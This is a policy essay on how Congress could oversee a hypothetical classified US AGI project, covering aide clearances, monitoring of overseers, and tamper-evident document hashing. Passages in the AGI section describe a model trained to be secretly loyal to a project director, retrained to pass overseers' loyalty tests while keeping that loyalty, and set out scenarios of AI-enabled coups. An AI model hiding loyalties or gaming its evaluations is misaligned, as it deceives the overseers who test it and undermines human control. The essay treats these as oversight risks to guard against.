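The survey relied on the researchers' own accounts and had no comparison group, and the researchers most affected may have been more likely to reply. Still, anyone who looked only at the funding would have concluded that the attack failed.

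### Experiments on people who know they are watched

In 1978 the legal scholar Frederick Schauer said the assumptions about behaviour behind such "chilling effects" were "most likely unprovable", according to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*. Researchers have since found ways to test some of these assumptions.

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports an online survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. Karpa randomly divided them into three groups before asking about politics. One group read a reminder that the government might be able to see their online activity, another read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and the third read a neutral text. The reminder reduced responses to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points, while the assurance made no detectable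 difference.

The reminder's effect was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. If so, experienced overseers might be unusually cautious, and an agency's promise not to look at their searches might not reassure them much. But Kazakhstan's government often represses critics, and respondents lost nothing by skipping a question. Senators, by contrast, have constitutional protection, and voters may reward them for confronting an agency.

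*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports an experiment on actual legislators, although it tested publicity rather than secret monitoring. In 2010, the researchers worked with an online newspaper to publish web pages about 144 randomly chosen members of Vietnam's National Assembly. The pages carried transcripts and a daily scorecard of each delegate's questions and criticisms. Another 318 delegates without pages served as a comparison group.

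On average, the pages had no clear effect on delegates' performance. But in the places with the most internet subscriptions, where more people could read them, delegates with pages asked fewer questions and criticised ministers less than the comparison group. Delegates with pages were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011, mainly, it seems, because party leaders declined to renominate them or moved them to districts that were harder to win.

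In *Sunshine works*, a World Bank paper, Anderson (2013) disputes this interpretation. He argues that for more than 80% of delegates, the same results predict a positive effect, though one too small to distinguish from chance. He also points to differences between the two groups before the experiment began. The evidence that exposure silenced delegates therefore depends heavily on a minority in the most connected provinces.

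American senators do not need a ruling party's permission to stand for re-election, so the Vietnamese results are a poor guide to how they would behave. A Senate aide's position is closer to that of a Vietnamese delegate. The aide needs a clearance from the executive, much as the delegate needs a nomination from the party, and can lose it without voters having any say. The experiment gives more reason to worry about aides than about senators, but it is indirect evidence for both.

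### The security case for vetting overseers

Committee staff do sometimes break their committee's rules. James Wolfe was the Senate intelligence committee's director of security for more than 28 years and was responsible for the classified information that agencies sent it. In October 2017 he gave a reporter nonpublic but unclassified information about a witness whom the committee had subpoenaed.

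The FBI was already investigating a leak of classified information to a news organisation. When agents interviewed Wolfe that December, he lied about his contacts with reporters, including one who had co-written the article that prompted the investigation. In June 2018 a grand jury indicted him on three counts of making false statements, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. He pleaded guilty to one count in October, and prosecutors dropped the other two.

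That December, Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson sentenced Wolfe to two months in prison and a $7,500 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge*. She also ordered four months of supervised release, with 20 hours of community service a month. Prosecutors had asked for two years in prison, Courthouse News' *Senator Staffer Gets 2 Months for Lying to FBI* reported. Jackson considered his role as head of security an aggravating factor, according to BuzzFeed News' *Former Senate Intelligence Committee Staffer James Wolfe Will Serve Two Months*.

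The case is a good argument against leaving a committee to police itself, because Wolfe, who was in charge of the committee's security, was breaking its rules. It also supports letting investigators obtain phone records when they have good reason, since such records helped expose him. It is weaker evidence for clearances, because he had worked with classified material for decades.

Even without Wolfe, there is a broader case for vetting committee aides. An intelligence committee receives secrets from many agencies, while an analyst at one of them may see only a few programmes. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one aide could learn about several programmes and which of them Congress doubted. Some of the damage would be irreversible, because a foreign government might imprison or kill an exposed informant. A check that occasionally finds hidden debts or undisclosed foreign contacts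 could therefore be worthwhile even if very few aides ever become spies.

Agencies might share less with a committee whose staff they could not vet. They could brief members orally instead of handing over documents, remove names and dates, or wait for the committee to ask for each file. Informants and foreign governments might insist that agencies keep their information from Congress. If the Senate committee had refused to work in the CIA's reading room in 2009, it might have kept its independence but received far fewer unredacted documents.

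This argument is weaker when only a few people see the information, since agencies already tell the Gang of Eight, whose members they have not vetted, about some covert operations. Agencies would find it harder to extend that trust to dozens of aides.

### What would a fair test need?

Both claims are hard to test because there may be no record of the questions a committee was too afraid to ask or the leaks that vetting prevented.

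To test whether monitoring deters overseers, a researcher would need to know what they planned to ask before they learned they were being monitored. Suppose Congress moved its committees from agency computers to its own, a few at a time and in random order. The researcher could compare the committees that had moved with those still waiting, counting how often each group searched for sensitive files, requested documents or contacted whistleblowers. If the order weren't random, the most combative committees might move first and make the change look more effective than it was. Former aides could also give confidential accounts of questions they had dropped, if no agency could read those accounts.

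Testing whether vetting prevents leaks would require comparing vetted people with unvetted people. Aides, who are vetted, and members, who are not, allow a rough comparison because they read some of the same secrets. If vetting works, aides should leak a smaller share of the secrets they see. But investigators would have to look equally hard at both groups. In the 2017 and 2018 inquiries, they concentrated on aides, so they were less likely to catch a member. Members also have more to gain from publicity, so they could leak more even if vetting had no effect.

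Researchers may find it easier to study whether agencies share more with vetted staff. They could check whether senators who gained an aide with TS/SCI clearance after the Senate's 2021 change received more documents than before, and more than senators who already had such an aide. Most of the records are probably classified, so the researchers would need clearances.

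## Why would overseers of a classified AGI project be more exposed?

As of early December 2026, no public record shows that the United States has a full classified AGI project. If the government started one, its overseers would face the same pressures as the Senate aides at the CIA, some of them stronger. They would have to inspect the AI on the project's own computers, with help from experts who might hope to work for the project. The project could also use AI to read everything the overseers typed.

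### Proposals for a state AGI project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress created, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. This was the top recommendation in its annual report (The Washington Times, 2024). The original Manhattan Project is a poor model for oversight because the War Department told only a few congressional leaders about the atomic bomb, and most members voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Gibbons (2026) rejects the comparison on other grounds, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

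According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a government could create a national project by nationalising AI companies, starting its own project or partnering with the companies. To succeed, the project would probably have to prevent unauthorised AI development elsewhere, for instance by absorbing friendly developers.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The project might be able to use those powers to take so much computing capacity that nobody else could train a leading model, without the government having to nationalise anything. She notes that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

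Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralising AGI development is wise, but she proposes ways to make it safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model. Technical teams would report dangerous capabilities to the board, selected executive officials, internal auditors and a risk monitoring team. Congressional committees are not on that list, so they might still depend on the project or the White House for warnings.

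Another proposal would spread control among several countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares a U.S.-led allied project with a purely national one. The allied project would be less secure, but it would probably be harder to misuse because several governments would share the decisions.

Some supporters of public ownership do not want a secret race with China. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls on the American left to expropriate the AI companies, which he considers dangerous and increasingly embedded in the security state. But if the government classified the companies' work after taking them over, Congress could know less about it than before.

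The main argument for watching such a project closely is that its leaders could use AI to take power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that one person or a very small group might be able to stage a coup even in an established democracy. A coup normally needs many supporters, but leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would need far fewer. The heads of an AI project could also build systems secretly loyal to them. These predictions concern AI more broadly capable than humans, and no such coup has happened. They suggest that the people running the project could have the most reason to evade oversight.

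### What exists in late 2026

The nearest public programme to a classified AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it, and its work includes nuclear weapons, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Darío Gil, a senior department official, said some of its AI models would be classified, FedScoop reported.

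The mission is still not an AGI project, because it is meant to use AI for science, energy and weapons work. IFP, a think tank, notes that the order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, while the department has set 26 challenges. IFP wants the department to define its goals more clearly so that Congress can fund the mission and hold it accountable. Members can already question the mission's budget in public. According to AIP, a physics organisation, Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, welcomed the mission but warned that cuts at the department would harm it. The mission appears to have no dedicated congressional overseer.

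Congress has directly addressed AGI in defence law, though only by asking for a study. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2025). Lawmakers put a version in the annual defence bill as the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Senior Pentagon leaders would sit on the committee and examine the military implications of AGI (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025).

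The provision became law that December. According to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. That report could help legislators prepare for an AGI project, but the Pentagon will write it, and the duty to report does not give legislators' aides access to a model.

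A newer Senate bill would have the defence secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If the contractors reported only to the Pentagon, Congress would still have to ask the Pentagon for the information.

Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" in the White House, using his preferred term for AI. He said it would coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reported that it has four members and is led by Jay Clayton. The force is not a project to build AGI, and Congress has no evident role in it.

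The government's existing AI testers are moving closer to the White House. They work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department division with a budget of $10 million a year. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration also planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

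CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress its findings, while others think CAISSI could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. The White House also completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Congress therefore has little independent information about the most advanced models, even though private companies still build them.

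### Inspecting a model on the project's computers

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. But a project would be reckless to let anyone carry that drive to Capitol Hill, and a committee would need a large computer system to run the model.

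A training run, the computation that produces a model's weights, may occupy a whole data centre for weeks and is even harder to inspect from a committee room. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could become dangerous before training is complete, or while only the project's staff are using it. She wants technical teams to report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model shows a listed capability. Overseers who waited for a finished model could miss the danger, so they would need repeated access to the project's systems.

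Overseers of other secret programmes also have to visit the programmes' facilities, as the Senate aides did at the CIA. But those aides were mostly reading documents written in the past, which did not change when the CIA learned which ones interested them, whereas an AI model can change once the project learns what its overseers are examining.

Suppose an aide suspects that the project's director has trained a model to secretly obey the director. The director is unlikely to have written this down, so the aide has to test the model. The aide gives the model imaginary situations, such as a conflict between the director and a court, and looks for signs of hidden loyalty. The project's computers would log every test. If the director saw the log, engineers could train the model to pass those tests while leaving the loyalty in place.

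The managers of a missile programme could also prepare for a test they knew was coming. But altering hundreds of missiles would be much harder than retraining one model, and easier for an inspector to notice.

### Few independent experts

A committee would need aides who could design such tests and tell whether the project's answers made sense. Congress knows that it lacks expertise. In November 2026, 26 House members formed an AI safety caucus and promised to seek help from outside experts (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). But a caucus is informal and cannot subpoena a secret programme. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a formal committee of both chambers to deal with AI that automates AI research. That committee would have to recruit from the same small group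 of people.

Many of the best candidates for oversight staff would have worked for the project or hope to. Former employees make good inspectors because they know how the work is done and where problems are likely to be. But they may have friends on the project, and an aide who wants to return has a reason not to embarrass its managers. The managers would not have to threaten anyone, since the aide would already know that they control hiring.

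Nuclear weapons oversight has a similar problem, because hardly anyone can learn to design a warhead outside the government's laboratories. AI oversight currently has an advantage because rival companies, universities and independent testers all employ people who understand advanced models. A project that absorbed the companies would remove much of that advantage, and after a few years the experts still outside might not know how its newest models worked.

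### Control over the secret, the access list and the witnesses

A single programme could control both the AI and the list of people allowed to see it. Secret programmes commonly control who can see their work, and an AGI project would not automatically have more legal power over its overseers than other secret programmes have. Its legal power would depend on which agency ran it and who handled its clearances.

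The bigger change may be that Congress would have fewer independent sources of information. Overseers rarely rely on official documents alone. They may also hear from employees, contractors with complaints, or other agencies with a different account. If one national project replaced its competitors, overseers would lose rival companies as a source. If AI then replaced many of the project's employees, fewer people would know what the project was doing and be able to blow the whistle.

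Forethought fears that a coup would be easier if leaders needed fewer people to cooperate. A director who no longer needs hundreds of people also has hundreds fewer potential witnesses. Congress would then depend more heavily on its few cleared aides, so a threat to any one of them would be more damaging.

### How AI could make monitoring continuous

Agencies can already collect far more data about their overseers than people have time to read. In 2014 the CIA needed contractors to interpret its records of the Senate aides' activity. A language model could read the same records continuously.

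For a rough comparison of human and AI readers, suppose 20 aides each generate 200 pages a day of messages, searches, notes and opened documents, at 500 words a page. That is 2 million words a day. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 133 hours to read one day's material, so the project would need about 17 full-time readers. An AI model would process the same material as roughly 2.7 million tokens, the short pieces of text by which companies usually charge for AI. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $13 a day.

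The conclusion would hold even if the price were several times higher, and a project with its own data centres would have plenty of computing power. The project could ask the model for a daily summary of what each aide seemed to be investigating. Before every hearing, each official could then receive a list like the one Bondi had of Jayapal's searches, along with the questions each member was likely to ask.

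No agency is publicly known to have used AI to monitor its overseers in this way. Civil liberties groups have raised the broader problem. In June 2026, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told a House subcommittee that governments should not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). His warning was about government AI in general, so it is not evidence that anyone is reading congressional aides' messages. The reasons to expect such monitoring are the low cost of reading text with AI and what agencies have done with slower methods.

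Cheap monitoring would also produce many false suspicions. Suppose the 20 aides each send 100 messages or search queries a day, and the AI wrongly flags one in 1,000 as suspicious. Even that low error rate would produce two false alarms a day, or about 500 in a working year. Managers who wanted to remove a troublesome aide could choose from hundreds of flagged messages and searches, each of which might look like a genuine security concern.

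AI could help the overseers too. A committee with its own AI system might search millions of pages in days instead of years, and would need fewer aides. But if the aides used the project's own assistant, their questions would reveal even more than their searches, because people tend to explain to an assistant what they are looking for and why.

### The case for stricter vetting

The security argument is stronger here than for most secret programmes. Someone who steals a model's weights has a working copy, provided they have enough chips to run it, whereas someone who steals a report about a weapon still has to build it. The thief could remove the model's safety restrictions, and the project could not get the copy back. If the model could help design weapons or carry out cyberattacks, one theft might do more harm than exposing many ordinary secrets.

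Foreign governments already have reason to try to steal AI technology. In July 2026, former officials told the House intelligence committee that U.S. agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies may be unable to protect their model weights from well-resourced states without government help.

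An aide could do serious harm without access to the model's weights. Some of the project's most valuable secrets might be improvements to its training methods, which an expert could memorise and explain in a conversation. An effective overseer needs to understand those methods, so the best-qualified aides would also be attractive targets for foreign spies. It is therefore reasonable to vet them at least as carefully as the project's own engineers.

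The risk of theft is mainly a reason to control who can copy a model's weights. An aide can test the model on a screen without being able to download it, and hackers may not need help from anyone in Congress. Vetting aides also would not stop a director from misusing the model, since the director does not have to steal it.

Strict vetting would make the shortage of experts worse. Many AI researchers have studied or worked with people from other countries, including China, and clearance investigators look closely at foreign contacts. Some of those contacts would justify refusing a clearance. But the project's leaders could often cite a foreign contact as a reason to keep out a well-informed critic, and a committee chair would find it hard to argue for taking the risk.

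## How could control over the overseers' clearances be limited?

Congress could let the executive investigate the aides who oversee a classified AGI project without letting the project decide which aides to accept. At present the executive gathers the facts about an aide, judges them, and can later withdraw access. The congressional committee that once oversaw nuclear weapons had unusually strong rights to information, but it probably relied on the agency it oversaw for its clearances.

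### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In 1946 Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme. The committee had nine members from each chamber. By law, the AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the committee, notes that the AEC might have ignored this duty if Congress had imposed it by resolution instead of statute.

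The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's requests about atomic energy. The committee could hire whatever experts it wanted and let its employees carry firearms. It could classify material it produced, using the executive's standards, and it owned its files and decided how to protect them.

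The AEC probably cleared the committee's staff, though the Act's provisions on the committee do not specify who did. According to records from the LBJ Presidential Library (1964), the AEC issued all clearances for atomic weapons information except those for the Defense Department and its contractors. In February 1958 it cleared Walter Jenkins to work for a Senate subcommittee on military preparedness, after the FBI investigated him.

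The committee became one of the most powerful in the history of Congress, even if the AEC did clear its staff. It wrote the AEC's legislation, and its senators held the confirmation hearings for AEC commissioners, so an AEC chairman who blocked an aide would have risked a damaging fight. From April 1948, the AEC also gave the committee its security files on AEC personnel, according to *Notes for Chapter Ten*, the source notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the bomb's physicists.

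These powers did not keep the committee independent. Senator Stuart Symington, who joined in 1971, was shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who championed nuclear submarines, had within it. Critics came to see the committee as a promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

### A real breach by the committee's staff

The committee's staff also caused a serious security breach. In 1952 its chief of staff, William Borden, set out to prove that the AEC, and particularly the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had neglected or even sabotaged the hydrogen bomb. *John Wheeler's H-bomb blues* (Wellerstein, 2019) describes how Borden's team compiled the bomb's history into a 91-page top-secret document. In January 1953 they sent a six-page extract to John Wheeler, a physicist who ran one of the AEC's bomb projects. They marked it only "secret" so that they could use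 registered mail instead of an armed guard. Wheeler lost it on an overnight train.

Borden called the FBI but refused to tell the AEC. When AEC officials found out, they complained to President Eisenhower. Most of the committee's members had not known the document existed. About six weeks after the loss, the committee questioned Borden in a closed session and soon dismissed him.

Borden told the members that the AEC was probably making a fuss to distract them from its own failures. He may have been right about the AEC's motive, but there had been a real security breach. Wheeler, who had lost the pages, was reprimanded but kept his clearance because the AEC needed him.

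An agency can have a selfish reason for reporting a genuine breach, so evidence of its bad motive should not be enough to clear an aide of wrongdoing. A fairer test would be whether the agency would remove one of its own employees for the same conduct.

### How courts get cleared staff

Federal judges' law clerks, unlike the judges, need clearances. In a criminal case involving secrets, the Justice Department both prosecutes the defendant and arranges clearances for the judge's staff. Rules issued by Chief Justice John Roberts, which took effect in January 2011, are meant to limit this conflict of interest. According to the text republished on the website CustomsMobile, the court appoints a security officer from a small group in the department. The officer answers to the court and must be neutral. The executive's usual standards for clearances apply, but the court can ask for a faster decision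 or borrow government employees who already have clearances. Anyone with a security concern about a member of the court's staff must tell the court as well as the department.

Reagan (2013), in *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges, says that these officers are not lawyers, work separately from the prosecutors and often help the defense. He also cites *United States v. Smith* (1990), in which a federal appeals court held that the executive may investigate court staff for clearances without violating the separation of powers. The case did not concern Congress, but it suggests that judges would be unlikely to strike down the current clearance system for congressional aides.

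The Justice Department also has a reason to clear court staff promptly. If it cannot protect its secrets while giving the defendant a fair trial, the judge will ordinarily dismiss the charges. But an AGI project would lose nothing if a Senate aide waited a year for a clearance. Congress could change that by barring the project from buying more computing capacity while any overseer's complete application has been pending for more than 90 days.

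### Separating the check from the decision

Norway separates the background check from the decision to grant a clearance. Its parliament elects the members of the EOS Committee, which oversees the intelligence and security services, and they need the highest level of clearance. The National Security Authority, an executive agency, only carries out the background check, while the parliament's governing board, the presidium, decides whether to grant the clearance. The separation is imperfect because the committee also oversees the agency that checks its members. The presidium's role covers the committee's members, so Congress would go further than Norway if it applied the same idea to aides.

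In 2010 the Congressional Research Service listed who in Congress could decide on clearances, including party leaders, a chamber officer and a special panel. It was discussing clearances for members, but they could also decide on clearances for aides. The service said likely objections were that inexperienced officials might make unfair decisions and that unproven allegations from the background check might reach other legislators or the Justice Department.

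Congress could choose among four arrangements for clearing the staff of an AGI oversight body. The executive could continue to decide who is cleared. An executive agency with no part in the AGI project could decide instead. The chamber's security office could decide, using a background check by the executive. Or Congress could write the conditions into a statute, so that anyone hired for a listed post who met them would be eligible for clearance. The table compares how each arrangement would handle five ways of obstructing an aide, and then an aide who really is a spy.

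| | Executive, as now | Agency outside the project | Chamber's security office | Conditions in a statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal at entry | The project's own agency may decide | The project can only supply information | The executive can only slant the background check | The executive must prove a listed ground |
| Delay | No fixed limit | Possible without a deadline | The background check can still stall | Possible unless eligibility starts on a set date |
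| Denial of need to know | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection unless the statute covers it |
| Sudden revocation | One official can do it | The project must persuade another agency, but the president can order it | The executive must persuade the chamber | The executive must prove a listed ground |
| Pretextual allegation | The accuser may also be the judge | A separate agency checks the facts | The chamber can consider the motive | The dispute is over whether the facts fit the list |
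| A real spy | Fastest response | Fast if the agencies cooperate | The chamber might protect its own | Slow without an emergency power |

If an outside agency controlled the overseers' clearances, the project's director could not remove a critic unilaterally. But all the agencies answer to the same president, and the August 2025 revocations came from the head of the intelligence community. Choosing the agency would also be difficult, because the Defense Department carries out most background checks but might run the project itself.

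A statute could reduce the executive's discretion only if its conditions were precise. Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires the responsible agency to determine that giving someone access to nuclear secrets "will not endanger the common defense and security", a standard so broad that the agency keeps most of its discretion. But under a precise list of grounds for denial, an aide might get a clearance despite several worrying problems that each fell just short of a listed ground.

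Letting the chamber's security office decide clearances would best protect aides against retaliation. The office could apply the existing national guidelines and have an agency outside the project do the background checks. The main risk is that the majority party might refuse to clear the minority's aides or excuse problems with its own. The minority therefore needs a right of appeal, as does the executive in case the office clears someone dangerous. If a president would not accept this arrangement, having an outside agency decide clearances by firm deadlines would still be better than the present system.

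None of this would help a cleared aide if the project refused to show them a particular file. Congress would also need to require the project to inform the committee, as it did the AEC, and let the chair or the ranking minority member certify which aides need which material. The project could object within five days but would have to explain what harm it expected. The law could still bar aides from copying a model's weights.

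### Rules for revoking access

Before revoking any aide's clearance, the executive branch should state in writing what the aide did, when, and which security guideline it broke. A single list of possible faults covering dozens of people would not be enough. The chair and the ranking minority member should receive the statement at the same time, because a chair from the president's party might welcome the loss of the minority's best investigator.

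The aide should keep access during the dispute except in an emergency. The law could define an emergency as specific evidence that the aide has given secrets to an unauthorised person, is about to do so, or is secretly working for a foreign government. Talking to a reporter or having relatives abroad would not qualify on its own. An emergency suspension should end after ten days unless an appeal panel extends it. Without these limits, the project could call every dispute an emergency and keep an aide out until the inquiry was over.

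The panel could have three members: a retired judge, a person chosen jointly by the chair and the ranking minority member, and a security official from an agency outside the project. They would need to see all the evidence, including any from secret sources. The aide's lawyer, if cleared, could see it too, and the aide would receive a summary. Criminal courts already allow such summaries if defendants can defend themselves about as well as they could with the original evidence.

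Because many innocent people can fail a polygraph, nobody should be able to require one for access or ask an aide to volunteer for one. The panel should ignore test results even if they favour the aide, because otherwise aides who had not taken a test would start to look suspicious.

Letting an accused aide keep working is risky because some accused aides will be guilty. The committee could reduce the risk by having a second aide present when the accused aide reads new material. It could also keep a few cleared substitutes ready, so that a wrongful suspension would do less damage to an inquiry. It could perhaps borrow them from the GAO, which already has cleared staff.

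### One allegation, from start to finish

Two hypothetical cases involve the aide described earlier, who is testing a model for secret loyalty to the project's director. In the first, the project's security staff learn that the aide broke the rules by not reporting two meetings with a former colleague who now works at a Chinese university. They want the aide removed. In the second, the FBI has messages in which the aide passes details of the project's training methods to a foreign intelligence officer. The deadlines in the table are illustrative, and "the office" means the chamber's security office.

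| Deadline | Unreported meetings | Evidence of spying |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The project sends its evidence to the office, and the aide keeps access | The FBI calls the office, which suspends access within an hour |
| Day 1 | The chair and ranking member receive the written cause | The chair and ranking member receive the written cause and must keep it secret if the FBI asks |
| Day 5 | The aide receives the cause and can consult a cleared lawyer | The aide receives a summary, unless this would harm the investigation |
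| Day 10 | The project hands over records of similar cases among its own staff | The panel reviews the evidence and extends the suspension |
| Day 20 | The aide replies in writing | The aide may reply in writing |
| Day 30 | The office decides | The office revokes the clearance |
| Day 40 | Either side may appeal | The aide may appeal |
| Day 60 | The panel gives a final decision with reasons | The panel gives a final decision with reasons |

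In the first case, the project's records will probably matter most. If four of the project's engineers had failed to report similar meetings and received only warnings, the office should also give the aide a warning, unless it found something worse. If the project had removed all four engineers, the aide would have little reason to complain. The aide's tests of the model would be relevant only if the project had treated the aide more harshly than its own staff.

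The second case shows why the executive must be able to cut off access immediately. But the FBI might prefer to leave the aide in place for a few days to identify the foreign officer's other contacts, so the law should permit, but not require, an emergency suspension. One of the two legislators who are told might also warn the aide. If the evidence implicated either legislator's office, the FBI could tell the leaders of both parties in the chamber instead.

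These rules would not catch a spy whom nobody suspected. Catching one would depend on the original background check and later monitoring, as it does now.

### Protecting an aide's later career

An aide who wins an appeal may still worry about finding the next job. Under the House procedures POGO described in 2020, a staff member who changes posts loses their active clearance until somebody determines that the new work requires it. An aide who leaves Congress for a government laboratory would similarly depend on the new employer for a clearance.

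Congress could let former aides appeal a refused or delayed clearance to the same panel for five years after they leave. It could also forbid agencies from reusing an allegation the panel had rejected, unless they had new evidence. These rules would not help an aide if a contractor quietly decided not to interview them.

The project could also influence aides by offering them jobs. A permanent ban on working for the project would deter many of the experts a committee needs. A more reasonable rule would forbid job talks while an aide is overseeing the project and require a year's wait afterwards, with Congress paying part of the aide's salary during that year.

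### What would need a law?

Each chamber could make some of these changes through its own rules. It could require its security office to tell the ranking minority member about any action against an aide, publish waiting times, keep cleared substitutes and forbid its staff to discuss jobs with the project. But chamber rules do not bind the executive, so Congress would need a statute to set deadlines for agencies, keep an accused aide's access open, create a binding appeal or stop agencies from requesting polygraphs.

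Congress could require advance notice and a waiting period before a revocation, as it did in 1951 when it made the AEC wait 30 days before sharing restricted atomic data with other countries. It could not let the committee cancel a revocation by a simple vote. The atomic energy committee had a similar power over some AEC decisions, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

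A president would have the least reason to object to written causes and notice to Congress, because the executive would still make the decision. The objections would be much stronger if the law forced the executive to show secrets to somebody it considered dangerous. The president could cite *Egan* and claim that the Constitution gives the executive the final decision. That claim would threaten decisions by the chamber's office, continued access during a dispute and any binding appeal.

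Congress could answer that it has regulated access to secrets before. It created a legal category of nuclear secrets and set the standard for access to them, and it ordered the Chief Justice to write the security rules for courts after consulting the executive. These precedents support a statute on access to AGI secrets, but they don't settle whether Congress could overrule the executive's judgment about an individual, because the executive still decides who receives a clearance in both systems.

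The appeal panel might face a separate challenge because legislators would help choose a member who could overrule an executive agency. Congress could instead let the president appoint all three members with the Senate's approval, but a president might then claim the power to fire them.

Congress might avoid some of these disputes by making the project's funding depend on the rules. The president could still call the conditions unconstitutional, but the project would risk losing its money while the courts decided. Congress would have the most bargaining power before it approved the project's first budget.

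## How could overseers' reading and communications be kept from the agency?

An agency cannot log what overseers read on computers it does not control. The simplest protection is to copy the documents onto machines that the committee owns, in a SCIF that the committee controls. The committee's own technicians would run the machines, which would not be connected to the internet or the project's network. The technicians' clearances would need the same safeguards as the aides', or the project could shut down the reading room by revoking them.

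The committee could easily store its own copy of the agency's documents. The 6.2 million pages that the CIA showed Senate aides would take up about 620 gigabytes as scanned images of 100 kilobytes each, which fits on a portable drive. The agency's more serious objection would be that a second copy gives spies a second target. The committee could reduce that risk by accepting codes in place of informants' names and visiting the agency when it needed a real name.

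Who owns the computers overseers use matters more than where the computers are. Raskin and colleagues asked the Justice Department to provide computers on the Capitol grounds, but the department could still have logged searches on its own machines.

### What the agreement should say

After its dispute with the Senate, the CIA accountability board called for signed agreements on future shared networks. It proposed keeping copies in three offices, all of them inside the CIA. The board also noted that it had seen no rule on when an agency document became the committee's property, which was one cause of the 2010 dispute over missing documents. An agreement with an AGI project could settle these points in advance:

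- A document joins the committee's collection when both sides sign for it, and the project cannot take it back without the committee's written consent.
- Only the committee's technicians may search its machines.
- Anyone who suspects a breach tells the chair, the ranking member and a security officer from outside the project within 24 hours.
- The technicians then preserve the evidence, and nobody examines it until the committee and the outside officer have agreed on what to look for.
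- The committee and the outside officer each keep a signed copy of the agreement.

### How to tell if documents go missing

The committee also needs to know if documents disappear or change, especially if the project insists on running the reading room itself. A computer can check this with a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint calculated from a file and commonly 32 bytes long, whatever the file's size. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same one.

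Suppose the project delivers 4 million documents. A list of their fingerprints would take up 128 megabytes, which the committee could keep on its own laptop. Every night its technicians would recalculate the fingerprints of the files in the reading room and compare them with the list. In 2010 the CIA removed 926 documents, and Senate aides may have taken about three months to notice. If the project removed as many, the technicians would find 926 fingerprints without a matching file and could identify each missing document by morning.

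Spot checks would work much less well. An aide who tried to open 1,000 documents chosen at random would have only about a 21% chance of picking any of the 926 missing ones.

The committee and the project could still argue later about whose list was genuine. A Merkle tree prevents this by combining all the fingerprints into one. The computer calculates a new fingerprint from each pair of fingerprints, then repeats the process on the results until only one value, called the root, is left. Both sides sign and date the root, which is short enough to print on a single line. Removing or altering any document would change the root, so neither side could substitute another list.

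The tree also provides a short proof that a particular document was in the delivery. With eight documents, the proof for document 3 needs three other values: the fingerprint of document 4, the combined fingerprint of documents 1 and 2, and the combined fingerprint of documents 5 to 8. Anyone can combine these with the fingerprint of document 3 and check that the result matches the signed root. Doubling the number of documents adds one value to the proof. For 4 million documents, the proof needs at most 22 values, or 704 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph.

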